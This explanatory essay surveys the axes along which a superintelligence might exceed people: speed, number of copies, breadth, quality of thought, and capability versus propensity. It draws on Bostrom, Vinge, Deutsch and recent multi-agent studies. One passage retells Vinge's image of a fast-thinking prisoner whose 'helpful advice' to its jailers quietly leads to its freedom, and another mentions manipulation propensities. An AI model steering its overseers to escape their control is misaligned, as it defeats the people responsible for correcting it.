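# Dimensions of superintelligence: speed, quality, breadth, creativity and social skill

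## What superintelligence means and what counts as a separate axis

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most current writing about superintelligence concerns artificial intelligence (AI), although the word also covers enhanced human brains and networks of many minds. No such system exists yet, but one could surpass people by thinking faster, running as many copies at once, thinking better, covering more fields, inventing more, or understanding and influencing people more skilfully. Each of these counts as a separate axis if one system can surpass another on it while being equal or worse on the rest. Speed is an uncontroversial example. Creativity and social skill are less clear cases, partly because the standard definitions of superintelligence treat them differently.

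### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definitions

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design even better ones. Because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities, a machine that is far ahead of people in mathematics but behind them in conversation does not qualify. In a remark included in organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

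In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) drew an early distinction between two ways of being superhuman. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast, such as a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight, but it might do better if someone rewired it first. Vinge also thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intellect.

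The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept of superintelligence its present name and form. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most capable people "in practically every field". Its examples were creativity in science, general wisdom and social skill. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a short text posted online that August, lists the same three fields in a different order. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

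The better-known definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). It no longer mentions creativity, wisdom or social skill. A second formulation in the book requires only that the intellect outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, notes that Bostrom concedes this formulation is vague.

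Under the 1998 definition, a brilliant system with no social skill cannot count as a superintelligence, because social skill is on the list. Under the 2014 definition it might, if social skill can be one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Bostrom probably did not intend to change his position. In a short essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he still used "intelligence" for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. But most people quote the 2014 wording, which leaves open whether a superintelligence must have these abilities.

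### Three forms, and why breadth is a further question

In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018).

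The collective form departs from Bostrom's 1998 paper, which ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. He remarked that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The 2014 scheme allows groups to qualify, but today's firms and research fields still do not, because they are among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence must far surpass.

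*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, treats the three "forms" of superintelligence as three ways of being better. This reading is better than the one the word "forms" suggests, which is three kinds of machine. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes, and can do all three at once.

Breadth, meaning how many different kinds of task a system can do, is a separate question. Bostrom's speed form assumes a mind that can already do everything a human mind can, and his collective form assumes good performance across many general domains, so neither definition shows what happens when breadth varies. Breadth does vary. A pocket calculator, for example, is faster than any person at arithmetic but can't do anything else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for any computing system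 that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including both the calculator and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In its hypothetical diagram of 20 domains, the savant beats people in two and the superintelligence beats them in all but three. Keep the Future Human's online guide, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, also lists generality, along with quality and speed, as a way to outperform people.

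### Artificial general intelligence and a higher bar

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish generality, which is the ability to pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, from human level, which is one particular standard of performance. Apes, for example, presumably have some general intelligence but don't reach a human level in most things that people care about.

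Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group largely from Google DeepMind, set out a more concrete scale in *From AGI to ASI*. They use AGI for a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

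The test limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, on which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They set this aside because it is even harder to meet, and because it could lead readers to forget that people would still be needed to direct the system's work toward purposes they find worthwhile.

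This standard is much more demanding than the one in Bostrom's 1998 paper, which compares a system with the best individual human brains. A system that matches human experts in a broad range of fields but doesn't exceed them falls somewhere between AGI and ASI on the DeepMind scale. The standard also combines several axes, including speed, breadth and the work of many minds, so a system could approach it by different routes.

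Genewein and colleagues draw loosely on the Legg–Hutter score, which puts intelligence on a single scale by averaging an agent's performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such scale could be more than an arbitrary choice. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate an intelligence level of 3.56 for some system, but another researcher could choose other weights and get a very different figure from an equally plausible measure. This objection is serious for any system that is ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, as current AI is. It matters less for superintelligence, because a system that is ahead in every field scores higher than people whatever the weights. But if a superintelligence only has to be ahead in "virtually" every field, somebody still has to judge whether the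 fields in which it lags are minor.

### Capability and propensity

All of these definitions concern capability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) show in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that the difference is mathematical as well as verbal.

The formula for capabilities is a standard one from item response theory, the branch of psychological measurement that relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of each question. The chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, so more ability always raises the chance of success. The formula for propensities multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),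 and rescales the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

Risk aversion shows why two limits are necessary. In the researchers' example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent chooses the third option and an over-cautious one chooses the first, so both miss the best option, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers used prompts to push traits such as risk aversion towards either extreme. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted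 performance better than either alone.

Much of what people call social skill is propensity rather than capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, altruism, agreeableness, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Working out what another person believes or wants is a capability, and a system can have it with a high or low level of any of these propensities. Capability and propensity can also be hard to tell apart in a test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly on persuasion tasks because it lacks the inclination.

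Measurement of propensities is at an early stage. Romero and colleagues had a language model judge which range of a trait, on a seven-step scale, each of 8,374 test items called for. It matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one step at both ends on 83.2%. Still, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers who assess systemic risks to examine a model's propensities, such as its tendency to make things up, as well as its capabilities.

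### Three senses of "separate"

Calling two abilities separate axes can mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

Two abilities are separate in concept if we can describe a system that has more of one and no more of the other. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed separates speed from quality in this sense. The test requires no data and is easy to pass. Arm length and height are separate in concept, even though tall people nearly always have long arms.

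Two abilities are separate in measurement if they vary independently across real systems, so that a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on which systems researchers measure. Two abilities might be correlated in people but not in machines, or the reverse.

Two abilities are separate in effect if increasing one while the other stays the same changes what the system can bring about. Engines and brakes both tend to improve with the price of a car, so they are poorly separated in measurement, but a car with a stronger engine and the same brakes behaves quite differently on the road. An ability may also vary independently and still matter little, because the system has another way of reaching the same result. *Superintelligence 5* summarises an argument of this kind by Bostrom. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have different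 "direct reach", since each is especially good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others.

Later sections test creativity and social skill in each of these senses.

### The general factor in human psychology

Psychologists have studied for over a century whether people's cognitive abilities vary independently. Charles Spearman noticed from children's school grades that pupils who did well on one kind of cognitive task tended to do well on others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts this history and reports that researchers have replicated the pattern, known as the positive manifold, many times and in many cultures. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, explained it.

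Researchers often estimate g with the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* explains that this sum, the first principal component, serves as a measure of g if the tests are reasonably broad, and that each specific ability also has some variation of its own. For example, if a vocabulary test correlates at 0.7 with g, then g accounts for about half of the variation in vocabulary scores (0.7² = 0.49). The rest comes from other sources, including real differences in verbal ability and measurement error.

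Psychologists disagreed early on about how much weight to put on that remainder. Spearman had emphasised one general factor, while Louis Thurstone argued for seven specific abilities. *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths* describes an emerging consensus that includes both. John Carroll's 1993 synthesis of hundreds of data sets did much to establish that consensus. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* notes that a general factor appears in almost all such data, though the correlations between individual tests vary considerably.

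The result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a hierarchy with three levels. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with g at the top, nine broad abilities below it, and more than 100 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include short-term memory, processing speed, visuospatial ability and crystallised intelligence, which is roughly the knowledge and verbal skill that a person has built up. They correlate with one another but are still distinguishable. New broad abilities can be added to the model, and they don't have to be independent of g. Creativity and social skill could therefore each be partly separate and partly general.

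The general factor is a statistical summary, and its cause is still disputed. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model, one alternative to a single underlying ability. In this model, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. The positive manifold is also imperfect. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, points out that individual test items often have low, zero or even negative correlations with the rest.

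If human abilities correlate because they share processes in the brain, as the sampling model holds, a machine with different processes could show a different pattern of abilities, even on the same tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are cautious about IQ tests for a similar reason. In people, a high score may indicate a more general set of abilities. Language models can already score above the human average, but that score alone is weak evidence of what else they can do.

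## Speed and number of copies

One mind can outperform another without thinking any better, either by doing the same thinking in less time or by running as many copies at once. Bostrom's speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence are the extreme versions of these two advantages. Speed and number of copies are both quantities, so we can calculate roughly what increasing them would achieve, and the gain is often much smaller than the increase.

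### How fast a digital mind could run

Bostrom's case for speed starts with hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times a second. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's claim that a computer's components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster.

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in detail. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024) quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

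The last figure is right if the emulation never rests. A thousand years is 8.76 million hours, and a millionth of that is a little under nine hours. The thesis example is also accurate, since a four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed gives 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break. Another of Bostrom's examples is less accurate. He imagines someone whose mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed watching a friend's teacup fall for "several hours". A cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

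Transistors ten million times faster than neurons would speed up thought by a smaller factor if a circuit needs many steps to do what a neuron does in one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, uses a generous allowance of 1,000 sequential transistor state changes for every spike of a neuron. Even then, a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

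That calculation assumes enough hardware for all the neurons to run at once. If the simulated neurons share processors, they must take turns, and the emulation slows down. In a paper on the advantages of digital minds, Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that an emulation running at human speed would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Running it 10,000 times faster would take 10,000 times as many operations per second.

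AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its cost, as long as computation is the main expense, so an owner in no hurry might run it very slowly. Below some speed, the cost of storing its memories dominates, and slowing it further saves little. The economist Robin Hanson's middle estimate for that speed is about a ten-billionth of human speed.

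In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) concluded that present computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed. Distance is a harder limit, because light needs about 37 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as a wait of ten hours. Bostrom suggests that a very fast mind might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

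Current language models handle text much faster than people do, but they write far less than 10,000 times faster. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. By 2025, commercial services could generate 100 tokens a second, or 4,500 words a minute. An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute and types about 45, so these services could write about 19 times faster than a person reads and 100 times faster than a person types.

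A comparison in bits gives a similar answer. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits per second, although our senses gather about a billion. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a language model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four letters per token, produces about 400 bits per second, or 40 times the human rate. The gap is larger for reading. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can process several books within seconds.

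These rates measure how fast a model produces text, not how fast it reasons. At 4,500 words a minute, a model could write out an 80,000-word thesis in about 18 minutes. But it may produce many pages of reasoning for each page it keeps, and most theses also require someone to collect data.

### What speeds up and what stays slow

Thinking faster is an advantage only relative to something slower. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined people living as software in a virtual world. If the computer running that world got faster, their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. They would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

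Speeding up only the agent lets it think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also receives less new information per hour of its own time. At a million times human speed, the agent would wait 114 subjective years for a measurement that takes an hour. Hutter suspected that there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

Speed can also improve the quality of a decision. Many search and planning programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the longer they run. A chess program of this kind plays better against the clock on a faster computer. A test with a time limit therefore measures speed and quality together, even though they are separate concepts.

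Most projects include some work that faster thinking doesn't shorten. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes the effect. Suppose that a fraction p of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then finishes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times sooner.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits, so that p is 0.9. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to just over three days, but the year of waiting remains, so the project runs about 9.9 times as fast. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine years shrink to about five minutes. This saves only three more days, and the project runs about 10 times as fast as it did originally.

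If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90% and 100 when p is 99%. But a fast thinker might raise p by replacing an experiment with a simulation, or by using the extra time to design one experiment that answers five questions. It could also run several experiments at once, if it had the equipment. In pure mathematics p is already close to 1, so the limit is much higher there than in biology.

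### Evidence from scientific research

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked for such bottlenecks. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists put most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would raise output by about a fifth if nothing else held the work up.

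About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

Amdahl's law describes one project from start to finish. A laboratory with many projects is more like a production line, whose output is limited by its slowest stage. If AI speeds up inventing hypotheses but not testing them, untested hypotheses pile up. This backlog has some value because researchers can pick the most promising idea from it, but a larger backlog doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

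Checking AI output also takes up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A researcher can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but has to test a predicted protein function in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

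The survey is limited because the scientists estimated their own savings and were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. Records of actual use are consistent with its results, however. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists hardly used the model for the fifth of tasks that scored lowest for AI capability, which includes most physical work.

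The same summary gives Anthropic's scenarios for faster research in statistics and computer science. Output roughly doubles with current AI, and reaches up to 15 or 16 times its original level if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. The researchers say these figures depend on their assumptions and are not forecasts. If Amdahl's law alone explained a 16-fold ceiling, about 6% of the original work would stay at its old speed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

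*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics on a ChatGPT research plan and found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is compatible with the bottlenecks, since a field can speed up a good deal and still move far more slowly than its fastest step.

### What copying makes possible

Each human expert takes more than twenty years to train. Once a developer has trained an AI system, a second one needs only a copy of the file and a computer to run it on. Genewein and colleagues list this "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. The copy can include the system's memories as well as its program, so it can start with everything the original has learned. Its owner can also pause it, back it up and restart it later.

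Two other listed advantages of digital systems matter for large groups: they can have far more working memory than people, and they can share experience directly. If one copy solves a problem, the others can receive a full record of how it did so.

Identical copies can pool their learning. During training, a model calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to its internal numbers that would improve its answers. A thousand copies can each calculate a gradient from different data, average the results and apply the same change. Every copy then benefits from data that only one of them has seen. People, by contrast, have to put what they have learned into words, and their listeners have to learn it again. Genewein and colleagues caution, however, that watching another agent's decisions from outside may not give a system enough information to learn to make such decisions itself.

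The number of copies depends on the price of running them. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. On that trend, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

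Owners can use the same computing power to run an AI faster or to run more copies of it. *Superintelligence 5* argues that speed is generally more useful, and gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. A group can't help much unless the task splits into parts, and its members must also put effort into communicating. The main exception is a group whose members know different things or approach problems differently, although a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

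Amdahl's law, which originally concerned computers with many processors, also applies to multiple copies of a system. If 90% of a task can be split evenly among 1,000 copies and the rest must be done in sequence, the group finishes about 9.9 times as fast as one copy would.

The growth of science has been a large natural experiment in adding more minds, but the results are hard to interpret. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals, and presumably of scientists, rose by about the same factor. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that scientists in a field can read and absorb only so much work. Others replied that early scientists had solved the easy problems. One said that the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon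 one atom thick, needed only a few wires, while later ones required much more difficult layered structures.

The disagreement matters for AI because copies that share memory could avoid much of the problem if attention is the bottleneck. If instead the remaining problems are harder, better communication would help less, and each new copy would still add less than the one before.

### Why similar copies add less than they seem to

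Groups can also judge more accurately than individuals. If many people estimate the weight of an ox, their average is usually more accurate than a typical guess, because some guess too high and others too low. Copies of one AI system gain less from averaging because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Suppose that n judges each make an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

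s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is 0, the errors are independent and the variance is s²/n, which keeps shrinking as the group grows. If r is 0.5, the variance never falls below s²/2, so a million copies reduce it only about as much as two independent judges would. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for other cases.

| Copies | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
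| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The values of r in the table are illustrative, and the value for a real group depends on the model and the question. An owner can lower r by giving the copies different information or by using different models. At r = 0.5, adding one judge whose errors were independent of the others' would help more than adding any number of copies.

The calculation applies to averages and similar pooled judgements, not to copies that do different parts of a job, such as translating different chapters of a book. It matters less when the group can recognise a correct answer once any member finds one, though this leaves open whether extra attempts can replace a better mind.

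### When several agents beat one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

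Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. They matched the total number of steps available to teams and single agents, so a team couldn't do better merely by doing more work. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. In a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team combined a central organiser with direct discussion between agents.

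On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate fell from 57% to 17% with an independent team.

The records of individual runs suggest why. To research a merger, one agent could read the news and regulations while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, because those jobs don't depend on one another. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three steps. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

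Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. Using this and other measurements, they correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the task configurations they had held back for testing. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since even their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on new configurations.

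The independent teams had the lowest average success rate, 37%, compared with 47% for single agents. Kim and colleagues explain that isolated agents repeat one another's errors and have no chance to correct them. This result is consistent with correlated errors but doesn't measure them, because the final step joined the outputs without voting on or comparing them. Earlier work had found that voting among several agents raises scores on one-shot questions, such as short programming exercises.

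A later experiment was less favourable to teams. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. In each team, one agent organised the work and spoke to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent's. It was also lower, by 13 and 22 points, in the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help.

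The design caused part of this failure. The organiser couldn't see the specifications of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and repeat the experiment, but they tested the fix only on a small scale. In one case, changing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team. The result is strong evidence against this particular team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

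Both experiments mostly tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. An owner who adds copies usually adds computing power as well, so a poor result for teams on a fixed budget does not mean that extra copies are useless. Yang and Shi removed the team's budget limit in the two cases where the rule favoured teams, and the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues used teams of only a few agents, so neither experiment provides much evidence about groups of thousands.

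A single agent can also take over much of what a team does. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team's members into "skills", sets of instructions that one agent calls on as needed. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. But once the number of skills passed a certain point, the agent became worse at choosing the right one, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped.

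### Will the next intelligence explosion be social?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next one to come from large societies of people and AI agents. They think the picture many writers have, of a single machine improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong".

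They argue partly from history, describing earlier leaps in intelligence as new forms of social organisation rather than improvements to individual brains. Language allowed each generation to build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, and in that respect the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

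Evans and colleagues also draw on experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that such models produce debates between different points of view without being trained to do so. They call this a "society of thought". The behaviour increased when developers rewarded base models only for correct answers, and encouraging it improved accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect that agents will also split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results.

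The debates are good evidence that varied points of view help a system to reason. They are weaker evidence that running many copies helps, because each debate takes place inside one model, with no need for messages between separate agents. Kim and colleagues would count that model as a single agent. It gets some of the benefits of a group without the problems that hurt their teams.

The historical argument is also weaker evidence about machines if past leaps in intelligence were social because people had no alternative. Human brains have to fit inside skulls and can't be sped up or enlarged at will, so our ancestors had to rely mainly on organisation. Engineers, however, can make a single AI system larger and faster.

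Even so, large groups of agents already exist. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on a shared message board. Genewein and colleagues describe two forms that much more advanced groups might take: a huge collective of nearly identical members that constantly share what they know, and a market of very different specialists. Identical copies could learn from one another most easily, and Bostrom expects duplication to give them well-aligned goals too. But mistakes would also be most likely to go unnoticed among identical copies, because the copies would tend to share them.

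## Quality of thought

Extra speed and extra copies let a mind do more of what it can already do, but they may not help with a problem it can't solve at all. In the sense that interests Bostrom, one mind thinks better than another if it can solve problems that the other would fail to solve even with far more time and help.

Bostrom's quality superintelligence has a very large advantage of this kind. He concedes that the idea is murky, partly because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. It is also hard to quantify. *Superintelligence 5* points out that we can picture a person thinking at ten times normal speed, but it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would be, because there are different ways to improve it.

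### Faculties that people might lack

Bostrom argues that much of our advantage over other animals comes from specific features of the human brain. Other animals have no complex structured language, make few or no tools, plan only a short way ahead and do little abstract reasoning. Slowness doesn't fully explain these limits, and neither does a shortage of brain tissue, since elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do. Numbers and organisation don't fully explain them either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have highly developed versions of many human abilities, while ants in large societies and chimpanzees with intensive human training do not. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

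Vinge's speeded-up dog illustrates the same idea. Vinge also suggested that one of our extra faculties might be the ability to imagine what would happen if we did something. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which has to try out each change in the real world. This new kind of thinking lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can.

The evidence from hunter-gatherers is weaker than it looks, because even an isolated band inherits its language and tools from earlier generations. The trained chimpanzees are better evidence, since they receive some of the same teaching and still don't match human abilities.

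Bostrom's next examples are people who lack one specific faculty. Someone with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but function well in other areas. If general brainpower were enough for every task, such narrow gaps would be hard to explain. Bostrom infers that many human talents need specialised circuits, and that there may be other possible talents for which no human has the circuits and whose absence we would not notice.

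The harm caused by missing a faculty is not direct evidence that adding a new one would improve thought. The comparison with animals gives more support, because language was once a new faculty. Bostrom thinks that another addition of similar value would make us superintelligent.

He also suggests two ways an artificial mind could think better than people do. The first is to have dedicated machinery for more kinds of problems. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, while textbook geometry feels hard because we must use slow, general-purpose reasoning. An artificial mind could have dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy. The second is to hold more in mind at once. People can hold only about four or five items, and a mind that held thousands might see at a glance relationships that we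 have to work out step by step.

### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there is any such gap above us. *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any other being could create. The argument draws on the theory of computation, which shows that a machine that can run any program can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator can't do this because it performs only a few fixed tasks. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a comparable jump to universality. On this view, a dog has not made the jump, however fast it thinks, and there is no further jump for a machine to make. A machine might have more speed and memory than we do, but people can use computers to add to their own.

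If Deutsch is right, no mind can surpass people the way people surpass dogs, and Bostrom's comparison with animals fails. It is hard to tell whether he is right. Science has explained a great deal, but a species with a blind spot could also explain a great deal and might not notice what it was missing.

Universality also puts no limit on how long an explanation takes to find. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand, even without understanding what the program is for. At one operation per second, that person would need about 32 billion years to do what a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second does in one second.

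A better way of searching for explanations may save far more time than any faster computer would. An advantage of that size is much of what Bostrom means by quality, though Deutsch could call it merely a difference in speed. They disagree only over whether some explanations are beyond humans even in principle.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something more capable. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others. Humanity has it too if we eventually build some form of superintelligence, though a superintelligence could create the other forms sooner than we could.

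Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ more in what they can do directly than in what they could eventually do by building one another. A speed superintelligence would be best at long series of steps that must happen in order, and a collective one at tasks that divide into parts or need many points of view. Bostrom considers quality superintelligence the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it may be able to solve problems that the other two, for all practical purposes, cannot.

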